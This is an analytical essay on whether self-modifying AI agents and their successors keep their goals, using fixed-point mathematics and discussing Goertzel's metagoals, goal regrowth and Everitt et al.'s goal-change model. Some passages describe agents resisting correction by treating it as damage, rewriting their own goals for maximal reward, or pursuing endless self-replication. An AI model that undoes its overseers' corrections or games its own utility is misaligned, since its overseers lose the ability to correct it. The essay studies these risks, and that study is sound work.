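The wording of a sentence often doesn't reveal whether it is grounded. In one of Kripke's examples, Jones asserts that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Normally we could check this by counting the true and false statements. But suppose that one of Nixon's statements is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, that the rest are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then Jones's statement and Nixon's statement about Jones are each true if and only if they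 are false.

A laboratory might tell its agent to adopt whatever goal a second laboratory's agent has. That instruction works if the second agent is trying to eradicate malaria. But if the second laboratory has told its agent to adopt the first agent's goal, neither agent has been given anything to do, and nobody could discover this by reading only one of the instructions.

### Five agents

In this example, a to e are agents. Agent a aims to make another agent just like itself, which we can treat as a again. Agent b aims to make c, and c aims to make b. Agent d aims to make e, and e makes nothing. We say an agent pursues the pure goal if and only if the agent it aims to make also pursues it.

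Since e has no target, it doesn't pursue the goal, and so neither does d. Agent a pursues it if and only if a pursues it, so the rule doesn't settle whether a does. Agents b and c either both pursue it or both don't, and the rule allows either. Four answers are therefore consistent with the rule: nobody pursues the goal, only a does, only b and c do, or a, b and c all do.

For any set S of agents, let Φ(S) be the set of agents whose targets are in S. The consistent answers are the fixed points of Φ, the sets that Φ leaves unchanged. For example, Φ({a, b}) is {a, c}, so {a, b} is not a consistent answer.

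Adding agents to S never removes any from Φ(S). By a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, every rule with this property has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others, and a greatest one, which contains all the others. Here, applying Φ to the empty set adds nobody, so the empty set is the least fixed point. To find the greatest one, we start with all five agents and apply Φ repeatedly. The first application removes e, the second removes d, and the third removes nobody, so the greatest fixed point is {a, b, c}.

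This rule has a greatest fixed point. Call a set self-supporting if the target of each member is also in the set, and let U be the set of all agents that belong to some self-supporting set. Then U is self-supporting too. If an agent's target is in U, then U with that agent added is still self-supporting, so the agent was already in U. U therefore contains exactly the agents whose targets are in U, which makes it a fixed point. Every other fixed point is self-supporting and so is contained in U, which means U is the greatest.

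On the least reading, an agent counts only if something outside the circular definition makes it count, and since nothing does, no agent counts. On the greatest reading, an agent counts unless something rules it out, so it counts if its chain of targets never ends. The equation G* = agi(G*, C) doesn't determine which reading is correct.

Kripke's smallest fixed point differs from both because it leaves a, b and c undecided. If "undecided" is allowed as an answer, there are three options for a and three for the pair b and c, so there are nine fixed points. In Kripke's sense, one fixed point is larger than another if it keeps all of the other's verdicts and adds more. None of the nine is the largest, because no fixed point can include both the verdict that a counts and the verdict that it doesn't. Kripke also considers the largest fixed point whose verdicts never conflict with those of any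 other fixed point. As the logician Melvin Fitting points out, "This sentence is true" has no truth value there either. Likewise, a, b and c remain undecided.

### One description, several interpretations

Banach's theorem and the anti-foundation axiom can each guarantee that there is only one unending nest, but this uniqueness applies only to the description. Similarly, "This sentence is true" is a single sentence, but its wording doesn't settle whether it is true. To interpret the nest, we have to say which agents pursue it. This means solving a second equation, which has four solutions in the example. Φ is not a contraction, since two answers that disagree about a still disagree about a after we apply it.

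Uniqueness does settle the interpretation if goals are scores for outcomes and we already know how each possible successor scores them. For example, the earlier version of agi that gives partial credit scores an outcome 1 − d(G, X) if the successor has the goal X, and 0 if there is no successor. Suppose again that outcomes with a successor have 80 per cent of the weight, and that all these successors are indifferent, scoring every outcome 0. G* then gives every outcome with a successor the same score s. The distance between G* and the indifferent goal is G*'s average score, 0.8s, so s = 1 − 0.8s, which gives s = 5/9.

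We got that definite number by assuming that each successor's goal was a settled fact, which is what we were trying to find out in the five-agent example. The program that compares its own goal text with its successor's also gives a definite answer for every design, because the texts can be compared whatever we decide about goals. It requires an agent that contains a particular text and can build another.

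### The contrary goal

If the goal is instead to make an agent that does not pursue this very goal, an agent counts if and only if it has a target and the target doesn't count. Agent e still doesn't count, so d does. Exactly one of b and c counts, but it could be either. Agent a counts if and only if it doesn't, so the five agents together have no consistent answer. Knaster and Tarski's theorem doesn't apply, because adding an agent to S now removes the agents that aim to make it. Negation has no fixed point among yes and no, which is also why Lawvere's theorem ruled out having an agent for every pattern of approval.

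If an agent can pursue a goal to any degree v between 0 and 1, the rule for a becomes v = 1 − v, and the only solution is 1/2. But applying the rule repeatedly doesn't lead to 1/2. Starting from 0, for example, it gives 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Allowing degrees doesn't settle the case of b and c either, since any two degrees that add up to 1 satisfy their rules. It also makes the original goal less definite, because a could now pursue it to any degree.

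Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. This isn't paradoxical as long as the other agent has plans of its own, but an anti-agent that targets itself succeeds only by failing. Armstrong also points out that an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and find out later that it is impossible. So a machine could store the contrary goal and act on it in some way. The contradiction arises only when we use the rule to decide whether agent a pursues that goal.

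### Adding an ordinary goal

For Goertzel's mixed form, the corresponding rule is that an agent counts if and only if its target counts and can achieve the ordinary goal I. Suppose that every agent except c can achieve I. Then b doesn't count, because its target, c, can't achieve I, and c doesn't count, because its target, b, doesn't count. But a is its own target, so it still counts if and only if it counts. This leaves two possible answers, that no agent counts or that only a does.

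The ordinary goal has therefore given us a reason to exclude b and c, but it can't give us a reason to include a. One bad successor is enough for a no, while a yes depends on every later agent. To get a single answer we need later agents to matter less and less. Let u be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well an agent does on the ordinary goal, let V be the value of the agent by the standard of the mixed goal, and let V′ be the value of its successor. Then let

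V = (1 − β)u + βV′,

where β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the successor counts. If we number the generations from 0 and substitute this formula into itself n times, we get

V_0 = (1 − β)(u_0 + βu_1 + β²u_2 + … + β^(n−1)u_(n−1)) + β^n V_n.

If β is below 1 and the values are bounded, the last term goes to zero as n grows, so V_0 is a discounted sum of u over all the generations. This is the only bounded solution, because the formula is a contraction with k = β. We have to exclude unbounded values because they allow other solutions. With β = 0.5, for example, we could add 1 to V_0, 2 to V_1, 4 to V_2 and so on, and the equation would still hold in every generation.

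With β = 0.5, the first agent's work has a weight of 1/2, its successor's 1/4, the next agent's 1/8, and so on. Suppose the first agent does nothing about malaria, the next two do as well as possible, and all later ones do nothing. Then V_0 = 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375.

Agents that target one another in a circle also get definite values. Suppose we give each of the five agents a score on the ordinary goal, assume each one makes its target, and count a missing successor as 0. The equations for b and c, which target each other, are then V_b = 0.5 + 0.5V_c and V_c = 0.5V_b, so V_b is 2/3 and V_c is 1/3.

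| Agent | Makes | u | V if β = 0.5 | V as β approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | c | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| c | b | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| d | e | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| e | nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At β = 1 the ordinary goal disappears and the equation becomes V = V′. Agent a can then have any value, and b and c can have any value as long as they share it. The same is true of all the agents in an endless line of successors. The equation therefore doesn't determine the values at β = 1, even though they approach definite limits as β approaches 1.

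### Parents who care about their children

Economists have long studied this equation, mostly as a model of families. Barro (1974), in *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, used a model in which parents care about their children's welfare to study whether government debt makes people feel richer. In the version set out by Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, a parent's utility is the utility of the parent's own consumption plus a discounted share of the child's utility, which includes a share of the grandchild's, and so on. Each generation cares directly only about the next, but acts as if it cared about all its descendants, with decreasing weight. Groth adds the condition that utility must not grow "too fast" over the generations, which excludes solutions like the one that doubles.

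The number of children also matters in this model. If a parent gives each child's utility a weight of 0.5 and has two children, the total weight is 1, and a single answer is no longer guaranteed. Groth therefore assumes that the discount rate between generations is higher than the rate of population growth. An agent that can copy itself with few resources could easily violate this condition, unless it values the average of its successors' utilities rather than their sum.

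In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) derived a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of consumption plans, from simple postulates about utility over an infinite future, including continuity and stationarity. Discounting therefore need not be just a device for making the sum converge. Bloise and Vailakis (2017) note in *Convex Dynamic Programming with (Bounded) Recursive Utility* that Banach's theorem no longer applies without discounting, but they show that the solution can still be unique under other conditions.

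When there are several solutions, someone has to choose one. Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, use Tarski's theorem to study a decision-maker who plans ahead with a recursive utility. They find that multiple solutions arise only because several utilities fit the same recursive equation, not because of the planning. They argue that the greatest solution should be privileged, whereas Kripke thinks the smallest fixed point is probably the most natural model of truth. With values between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the greatest solution gives a, b and c the value 1 and d and e the value 0, just like the greatest reading of the pure form.

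An agent might also care directly about all its descendants, not just its immediate successor. Galperti and Strulovici (2017) analyse such preferences in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* and find that generations with the same preferences can disagree about what to do. Suppose, for example, that an agent's value is its own u plus 1/4 of its successor's value, 1/8 of the next agent's, 1/16 of the one after that, and so on. To the first agent, a unit of u in the second generation is worth 0.25. A unit in the third is worth 0.1875, of which 0.125 is direct and 0.0625 comes through the second agent's value. The first agent would therefore like the second to give up one unit so that the third can have two. But the second agent values its own unit at 1 and the third's two units at 0.5, so it refuses.

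These agents have the same formula, but "my successor" refers to a different agent in each case. The disagreement doesn't arise with V = (1 − β)u + βV′, because the first agent ranks what happens after it the same way its successor does.

### What an agent with each form would do

On the least reading of the pure form, no agent counts as pursuing the goal, so nothing the first agent builds would satisfy it. The chess machine is no worse than any other successor, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

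On the greatest reading, the agent has a definite task, which is to start a line of agents that never ends. A line that stopped after a million generations would count for no more than e. Armstrong suggests informally that an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. We could recognise such an agent by that test, since wherever we put it, it would produce another agent that does the same. But the line could consist of almost anything that keeps building capable builders. The agent might well be dangerous, because a line that must never end could always use more materials and protection.

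At β = 1, the agent's behavior depends on how someone has set its values. A learning program that repeatedly replaces V with V′ will keep its initial guess for a forever, whether that guess is 0.7 or 0.2.

With β below 1, the agent weighs its own work against its successors'. Suppose it can choose between a line of agents that achieves the ordinary goal perfectly for ten generations and then ends, and an endless line with u = 0.1 in every generation. If β is 0.5, the first is worth 0.999 and the second 0.1, so it chooses the first. If β is 0.99, the first is worth about 0.096 and the second is still worth 0.1, so it chooses the second. So even a definite mixed goal can lead an agent to sacrifice most of the ordinary goal to keep the line going.

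### Self-reference and the level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. He therefore excludes goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's own level of intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time.

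The pure form refers to a successor's ability to figure things out, so it falls under the first exclusion when the successor is the agent's own later self. It is an odd case, though, because it requires a capable successor rather than a less capable one. Armstrong defends the thesis partly by arguing that an entity with almost any goal would try to build a superintelligence with the same goal, and that it would be strange if every such attempt failed. For most goals, building the superintelligence would be a means to something else, but in the pure form it is the whole goal.

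A critic of Armstrong has argued that the exception is much wider. A powerful agent that wants to change the physical world is part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. If its goal doesn't require it to keep this model accurate, the agent may find it easier to corrupt the model than to change the world. On this view, high intelligence limits which goals are viable, and the limit comes from cyclic reference in general, not just from goals that refer to the agent's intelligence.

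Another writer replied that an agent with a self-referring goal could build a separate optimiser of unlimited intelligence, whose goal would refer to the original agent instead of to itself. The critic answered that the goals were still circular, because the agent and the optimiser now referred to each other. The second writer accepted that some circularity is unavoidable for anything that is part of the world it acts on, but saw no reason for it to limit intelligence. Others thought that an accurate model was a means to most goals, so an agent wouldn't need a separate goal to protect the model.

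The reply seems right about intelligence, but changing what "self" refers to doesn't remove the circle from G*. If the optimiser's goal is to make an agent with the original agent's goal, then its goal is agi(G*, C), which is G* again. The critic is also right that a circle doesn't require any agent to refer to itself, as b and c show. With the pure form, their circle doesn't determine whether they pursue the goal, but with an ordinary goal and β = 0.5, it gives them values of exactly 2/3 and 1/3.

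## Do later agents keep the goal the first one had?

If agi is a contraction, a line of agents that starts out trying to eradicate malaria approaches the same G* as a line that starts out trying to spread it. If the two starting goals are 1 apart and k is 0.9, the two lines' goals are at most about 0.35 apart after 10 generations and at most about 0.005 apart after 50. Someone who could measure the fiftieth agent's goal only to within 0.01 couldn't tell which line it came from.

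A contraction F returns only G* unchanged, so later agents keep the first agent's goal only if that goal was G*. A function that preserved every goal would not shrink the distances between goals, so Banach's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

### Drift and errors

The proof of Banach's theorem also limits how far later goals can drift from the first agent's. For every n

d(G_0, G_n) ≤ d(G_0, G_1) / (1 − k).

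With k = 0.9 and a first step of 0.05, the drift can reach 0.5. An agent that compared its goal only with its immediate successor's might accept a difference of 0.05 without realising that the goals of later agents could differ from its own by ten times as much.

There is also a minimum distance between G_0 and G*. The distance from G_0 to G_1 is at most the distance from G_0 to G* plus the distance from G* to G_1, and the second term of that sum is at most k times the first. So G* is at least d(G_0, G_1)/(1 + k) away from G_0, which is about 0.026 in the example. If the first successor's goal differs at all from its maker's, then under a contraction the line of agents will never settle back on the original goal.

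Most of the drift can happen early. With k = 0.9, the first seven steps account for more than half of the bound, and the first 22 for more than 90 per cent.

Mistakes matter too. As before, if each successor's goal is up to ε away from what F would have given, the mistakes can push the line off course by at most

ε / (1 − k).

For ε = 0.01, the bound ε/(1 − k) is 0.1 if k is 0.9 and 1.0 if k is 0.99. With k at 0.99, the error can reach about 0.1 after ten generations and 0.63 after 100. That is not much better than no contraction, where errors of 0.01 per generation could add up to 1 after 100 generations.

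Under a contraction with factor k, the effect of a mistake shrinks to at most k^m times its original size after m generations, and so does any difference between two starting goals. A small k therefore removes both the mistakes and the original goal quickly, while a k close to 1 may keep both for a long time. Later agents would keep the goal and lose the mistakes only if something pulled them back towards that particular goal.

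### What the ordinary goal contributes

The mixed form looks more promising, because it repeats an ordinary goal I in every generation. Let F_I(X) = agi(X, I, C), and suppose that F_I is a contraction with the same k for every I. The starting goal G_0 still has no effect on the limit G*(I), which for a given C can depend only on I.

Let L measure how sensitive agi is to the ordinary goal, so that for every X

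d(agi(X, I, C), agi(X, J, C)) ≤ L · d(I, J).

Write A for G*(I) and B for G*(J). Since F_I leaves A unchanged and F_J leaves B unchanged,

d(A, B) = d(F_I(A), F_J(B)) ≤ d(F_I(A), F_I(B)) + d(F_I(B), F_J(B)) ≤ k · d(A, B) + L · d(I, J).

Moving the term with k to the left and dividing by 1 − k gives

d(G*(I), G*(J)) ≤ L · d(I, J) / (1 − k).

If L is 0.5 and k is 0.9, a designer who gets I wrong by 0.02 may move the limit by 0.1.

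This bound limits the damage from a slightly wrong I, but it doesn't show that I affects the limit at all. If agi did not depend on I, L would be 0 and every ordinary goal would lead to the same limit. We also need a minimum effect, with agi(X, I, C) and agi(X, J, C) always at least s · d(I, J) apart. A similar argument then shows that the two limits are at least s · d(I, J)/(1 + k) apart. For example, if eradicating malaria and spreading it are goals 1 apart, then with s = 0.1 and k = 0.9 their limits are at least 0.05 apart.

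In a favourable case, I is preserved completely. Suppose agi(X, I, C) scores each outcome by adding 0.1 times its score from I to 0.9 times its score from X. Then k is 0.9, L is 0.1, and the fixed point is I. Whatever G_0 was, the later agents' scores approach those from I.

But I stays the same here because we wrote it into F_I and used the same F_I in every generation. In a real line of agents, each agent has to copy I into the next and can make errors, which nothing in the equation corrects. If each copy shifts I by 0.01 in the same direction, then after 100 generations I has moved by 1, and the agents' goals have shifted with it. The contraction corrects the part of the goal that depends on the line's history, but we only assumed that I, the part we cared about, stays the same.

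### Goals late in the series

Goertzel reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about goals that include their own improvement. He pointed out that small errors could accumulate as each goal replaces itself with an improved version. Each new goal can stay close to the spirit of the one before it, but a hundred small departures can add up to a large one. This was his reply to an argument he had given first, that such a goal should be safe because respecting the spirit of the old goal includes requiring all later goals to respect it too.

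He tentatively answered that an extremely powerful mind, late in a long series of self-modifications, may keep its goals nearly constant in spirit. For systems with human-like goals, which would probably come at the start of the series, he knew of no reason to think self-modification wouldn't change their goals radically. He compared this to drawing a Koch snowflake, where each stage adds smaller triangles to the previous one. The first few stages look quite different from one another, but by the hundredth, successive stages are almost the same.

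The argument depends on the goals converging under his distance between hypersets, which is doubtful. But a contraction, where each change in the goal is at most k times the previous one, would give the same pattern. With k = 0.9 and a first step of 0.05, the first agent faces up to 0.5 of further drift, while the fiftieth after it faces less than 0.003. The fiftieth can be confident that its descendants will resemble it, but this doesn't assure the people who built the first agent that later ones will keep its goal.

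A commenter under the post argued that even if the goals survive perfectly, people may have chosen goals so vague that nobody would still want them at the hundredth iteration. The commenter gave the example of an agent that decides to protect the human race by killing a third of it. Low drift is therefore not enough, but if drift is high, the choice of starting goal hardly matters.

Goertzel (2014) had been more hopeful about one design. *GOLEM* describes an architecture that developers could wrap around many different AGI systems, with a narrow AI component to estimate probabilities. Goertzel argued informally that it might keep its initial goals while radically increasing its intelligence. Such a design must actively protect those goals, since repeated self-modification doesn't preserve them by itself.

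### Making each change smaller than the last

In his 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel tries to achieve stability by giving the system a goal about its own changes. The system spends most of its effort on its base goals, G(t), and some on a metagoal. After each short interval N, the metagoal requires

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some c below 1. (A system that had already stopped changing would violate this, because 0 is not less than 0, so he must mean "at most".)

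The changes add up to at most the first change divided by 1 − c. If the first change is 0.05 and c is 0.8, the goal moves at most 0.25. Suppose one system starts with the goal of eradicating malaria, at 0 on a line of goals, and another starts with the goal of spreading it, at 1. The first ends no higher than 0.25 and the second no lower than 0.75, so they remain at least 0.5 apart. Under a contraction, they would have ended in the same place. This metagoal preserves the first agent's goal better than a contraction does because it lets different starting points keep different limits.

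The metagoal has two weaknesses, however. It doesn't limit the first change, so a system that starts with a change of 0.2 may drift by 1 in total. It also limits each later change only relative to the one before. If an accident moves the goal by 0.1, the next change may be 0.08, the next 0.064, and so on, all in the same direction. The goal may then drift up to 0.4 further, and the metagoal never requires the system to return to its earlier goal.

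### From smaller changes to a stable distribution

Goertzel also makes a stronger claim about the metagoal. He describes the system over a longer interval M by a probability distribution R(t) over its possible states, including its goals and memories. A function F maps this distribution to the next one, R(t+M). He argues that F is a contraction on average, so that the system approaches a single stable distribution, R*, wherever it starts.

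To show this, he takes two initial states, x and y, with different goals, and argues that under the metagoal the difference between their goals shrinks by at least the factor c in each short interval. But the metagoal only relates a system's goal to that same system's earlier goal, so two systems can both obey it and move apart. For example, if one starts at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, each begins with a change of 0.05 away from the other, and c is 0.8, then they approach 0.15 and 0.85, and the distance between them grows from 0.2 toward 0.7.

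The second gap is that two systems with the same goal may still differ in the rest of their states. Goertzel expects the states to converge because he thinks goals largely determine a system's high-level behaviour. However, the systems may have quite different memories, and the metagoal gives the systems no reason to become more alike.

If F were a contraction, every starting distribution would approach the same R*. In the long run, a system that began with the goal of eradicating malaria and one that began with the goal of spreading it would have the same probability of having any given goal. Goertzel concludes that the system will most probably not let its top-level goals change much, but a single R* implies that its original goals eventually make no difference.

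A stable probability distribution over goals doesn't require a stable goal. For example, a system might have one of 100 goals arranged in a circle, and in each period keep its goal, move one place clockwise or move one place anticlockwise, each with probability one third. After 10,000 periods, it is almost equally likely to have any of the 100 goals, whatever its first goal was. Those probabilities then stay nearly constant, although the system's goal keeps changing.

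Goertzel recognises that random influences will keep the changes from dying out, and expects the system to settle into a small "tremor", like a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. A damped oscillator, such as a weight hanging on a spring in thick oil, stays near one place because the spring pulls it back there, while the oil only slows it down. The metagoal slows changes to the goal, as the oil does, but doesn't pull the goal back towards any fixed point.

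We can see the difference in a simple model where each change in the goal is 0.9 times the last, plus a random nudge of 0.001 in either direction. The typical change stays at about 0.002 per period, so the system looks stable from one period to the next. But the typical distance from the original goal is about 0.09 after 100 periods and 0.5 after 2,500, and it keeps growing. A metagoal that also measured the distance from G(0) could prevent this drift, but it would reduce the freedom to revise goals, which Goertzel wants to preserve.

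The paper acknowledges that the system may put too little effort into the metagoal, that noise may increase differences faster than the metagoal can reduce them, and that later self-modifications may work around it. Goertzel also says the proofs are "roughly sketched but not given with anywhere near full rigor". He wants to bias systems in a certain direction and doesn't think absolute guarantees are realistic. Even with this modest aim, the counterexamples matter because they show that a system could follow the metagoal perfectly yet lack the claimed property.

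Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, state the missing condition outright. For an AI system that talks with people, they require that the update of its motivational state satisfy

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1,

for any two states x and y. This compares two states directly, as a contraction does, but allows some slack. They intend it to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour, and present it as a requirement rather than deriving it from the 2024 metagoal.

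How much of the starting state can survive depends on the slack, ε. In the long run, the states reached from any two starting states are at most ε/(1 − c) apart. Suppose c is 0.9 and no two states can be more than 1 apart. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.1, so most of the largest possible difference disappears. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 1, and even a system that never changed would satisfy the condition.

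Mikeda and Goertzel describe two example agents, a companion and a research assistant, with the same architecture but different initial goal weights. When there is little slack, such a difference will last only if the designers build it into F, as I is in the mixed form. If it is only part of the starting state, most of it will fade.

### When the metagoal and the measure can change

A system that can rewrite itself can presumably rewrite its metagoal too, so Goertzel considers a version in which the metagoal also applies to itself. Each change to the metagoal must then be less than c times as large as the last. He thinks this strengthens the case for stability, because the rule that stabilises the goals is becoming stable too.

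But a rule can become stable at a useless setting. Suppose the system can change c, and raises it from 0.9 to 0.95, then to 0.975, halving the remaining distance to 1 each time. Each change to the rule is half the last, so the rule permits them all, and c stays below 1. But if the first change in the base goal is 0.05, later changes may all stay above 0.04, and after 12 of them the goal can have moved by more than 0.5. Goertzel avoids this by fixing c, but then the most important part of the metagoal can't change.

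In a further version, the system can also change d, the measure of how different two goals are. A more intelligent system may well find a better measure. Goertzel has the system apply its current measure to its goals, its metagoal and the change from one measure to the next. He thinks this circularity is harmless if measures are programs that can compare programs.

A single change of measure can defeat the purpose. Suppose the system's goal moves from 0 to 1 in twenty steps of 0.05, but the system permanently adopts a new measure that counts the first step as 0.05 and each later step as half the one before. By the new measure, the total drift is below 0.1, even though the goal has moved from one end of the original scale to the other.

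Goertzel's remedy is a fixed "super-metric" for triples of goals, metagoals and measures, which we can use to analyse the system but which the system itself doesn't use. He assumes that changes which shrink by the system's own measures will also shrink by this one. That holds if the measures agree closely enough. Suppose the distance by the system's measure is always between 0.9 and 1.1 times the distance by the fixed one. If each change is at most c times the size of the one before by the system's measure, it is at most c · 1.1/0.9 times the size by the fixed one. For c = 0.8 this factor is about 0.98, so the changes still shrink, but for c = 0.9 it is 1.1, so they might not. The system would therefore have to keep its idea of similarity close to ours, which is itself a kind of goal preservation.

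### Limiting the speed of change

Under what Goertzel calls moderated goal evolution, a system's goals may keep changing, but at a controlled pace. One version sets a target for how much the goals could plausibly vary during an interval, and requires the gap between the system's own estimate and the target to shrink by a factor c each time. If the target is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3, the gap of 0.2 might fall to 0.18 and then to 0.162. Read literally, the rule also requires larger changes to become plausible in a system whose goals are too stable.

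Another version uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point without a contraction. Here the metagoal has three parts:

1. The goal may change by at most a fixed amount b in each short interval.
2. The distributions that describe the system must stay within a compact and convex set, and each must depend continuously on the previous one. Convex means here that a weighted average of two permitted distributions is also permitted.
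3. The system must choose its self-modifications by an intelligent search, for instance by simulating many variants of itself.

Goertzel argues that the search will lead to a distribution that F barely changes. He thinks this approach suits minds with a great deal of computing power better than early AGI systems. He also extends it to metagoals and measures that change, by setting a separate limit on how fast each can change and assuming that all of them stay within one larger compact and convex set.

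Even if this works, it doesn't preserve the first goal. A limit of b = 0.01 allows a goal to move by 1 over 100 intervals. Schauder's theorem guarantees that a stable distribution exists, but not that it is unique, so it doesn't determine which goals the system will have. If every system that eradicates malaria goes on doing so, and every system that spreads it goes on doing that, then a distribution made up of only one kind is stable, whichever kind it is. An equal mixture of the two is also stable, but it describes a coin toss between opposite systems, not a system with a compromise goal.

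Goertzel finally suggests a hybrid metagoal that switches between these policies. If the system's base goals remain badly unsatisfied, it should lean towards changing them, even when the conditions for controlled change don't fully hold. If survival or growth seems infeasible under either kind of metagoal, it could set both aside for "more adventurous self-modification". Under this rule, a machine that had tried to eliminate malaria for years without success would have a reason to drop that goal. That may be sensible for a living creature, but it makes the first agent's goal less likely to last if it is hard to achieve.

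### Goals that grow back

In July 2026, Goertzel described goals that a system possesses because it would regrow them if they were deleted. The regrown goal must also control the system's behaviour, so repeating the old words isn't enough. He thinks most current AI systems would fail this test. If we delete a goal from a language model's prompt, nothing restores it, and the model could have pursued the opposite goal just as easily. A person's honesty also exists in habits, memories and relationships, from which it could presumably regrow.

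He describes possession by an imaginary dial that reads 0 when the goal is fully built into the system and in control of its behaviour, and rises as memories or connections go missing. A system possesses the goal if two conditions hold:

- Its ordinary operation, such as thinking, remembering and repairing itself, turns the dial back towards 0.
- Damage turns the dial up only in proportion to its size, so a small injury can't send the system wildly off course.

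In the mathematical version, the natural measure is the expected time a goal takes to recover. Researchers would copy a system into a sandbox, damage the goal by deleting its statement, erasing supporting memories or cutting its links to action, and then record whether the goal returns and how long it takes. Plotting recovery time against the amount of damage shows how much damage of each kind the goal can recover from, which Goertzel calls its regenerative depth. Researchers could leave some kinds of damage out of the first tests, then check whether the results predict how the goal recovers from them.

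Goertzel's 2013 argument from Banach's theorem needed all goals to approach one G*, whereas here each system only has to return to its own goal after a limited disturbance. One system can have the goal of eradicating malaria and another the goal of spreading it, and both can recover from small errors without becoming more alike.

The first of Goertzel's two mathematical results concerns a "gate", which vets a system's deliberate changes to itself, and a "weave", the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. A system with a perfect gate but no weave loses its goal at a slow, steady rate, because the gate can't stop forgetting, corruption or tampering. Without a gate, even a perfect weave can fail all at once if the system makes a single change too large to repair.

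The second result covers systems in which deliberate changes, damage and repair occur together. The dial stays low if repair between rounds lowers it by more than the next round of changes and damage raises it. Suppose each round raises the dial by 0.05. If repair can lower it by 0.06 between rounds, a system that starts at 0 never goes above 0.05. If repair can lower it by only 0.04, the dial gains 0.01 per round and reaches 1 after about 100 rounds, although no single round looks alarming. The gate should therefore depend on the system's current condition, and may reject a change that it would have allowed when the system was healthy.

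A change therefore no longer has to bring the system closer to its goal, as long as there is enough time for repair. For example, if repair halves the reading every day and the reading should not exceed 0.2, the size of each change can depend on the time between changes. When changes are one day apart, the reading falls from 0.2 to 0.1 between them, so each change may add 0.1. When they are three days apart, it falls to 0.025, so each change may add 0.175. This approach allows large changes at longer intervals, whereas the 2024 metagoal would have made the changes smaller and smaller.

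Goertzel also describes how to build this into OmegaClaw, his group's software for agents that combine language models with a knowledge graph. Each important value gets its own region of the graph, with the memories that support it and the links through which it affects decisions. Repair rules rebuild any missing parts. Because the rules can fire in different orders, developers have to check that every order gives the same value. If two orders give different values, the system never had one definite value to preserve. The repair rules also compete with other processes for computing resources, so an attacker could destroy a value without changing it directly, by depriving its repair rules of those resources. When the system changes its own structure, it needs a map from the old structure to the new one so that the rules can reattach the value in the right place. A successor with an entirely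 new design would depend on such a map for everything it inherits.

Repair restores whichever goal the dial measures against. A reader who commented under Goertzel's post objected that the dial shows only movement away from the current goal, whether that movement is damage or a justified correction. A system that firmly held a mistaken goal could therefore treat our correction as damage and undo it. Another reader pointed out that with many values and limited resources, repairing one value may damage others, so the system may never return to its starting point. Both objections seem right. The first means that the mechanism that protects the first agent's goal also protects any mistakes in it, so someone still has to decide which changes count as damage.

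*Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on agents that persist and modify themselves, describes a small experiment in which an agent's self-description and memory changed. When the original self-description was restored, the agent kept its later behaviour instead of returning to its original behaviour. This agrees with Goertzel's view that a goal is more than a stored sentence. The experiment is weak evidence about self-modifying systems in general, because it used one family of models and a few hand-made tasks, and it altered only text and memory, not the models' weights.

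A longer technical paper, also called *Goals That Grow Back*, contains the theorems and proofs behind the July post. Goertzel developed the paper in dialogue with Anthropic's Claude and his own agents. He claims that OmegaClaw systems can have goals, but he gives no recovery times or regenerative depths in the post and describes the experiments as still to come.

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post written the week after the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel plans a large set of tests for self-improving agents, including a "self lab", but acknowledges that his group doesn't have the tests yet. No one seems to have published measurements of a deleted goal returning, so even monitoring one value in a single OmegaClaw agent would provide the first.

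## Can an agent check that its successor has the same goal?

An agent that wants to eliminate malaria has a reason to build successors that want the same, even if its goal doesn't refer to itself. Everitt and colleagues turn Omohundro's argument for this into a theorem and prove that the argument fails for agents that evaluate the future in the wrong way.

### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

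In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step, so the agent can give itself any goal at any time. A utility function scores each history of actions and observations from 0 to 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
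- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing the actions, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that the new policy will choose the actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent's work against malaria earns 0.6 a year. The agent could keep its goal, or do this year's work and then adopt a goal that gives every history a score of 1. It would then have no reason to work, and each later year would be worth only 0.1 by the old goal.

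| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because doing so gives it the highest value any policy can have, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change.

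Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent does well by its first utility function almost by definition, since that is what it maximises. They also prove that every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are optimal by that function. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, adopting a policy that would choose worse after any of them would lower the expected score, so the agent doesn't adopt it. The result holds only for histories that the agent actually reaches.

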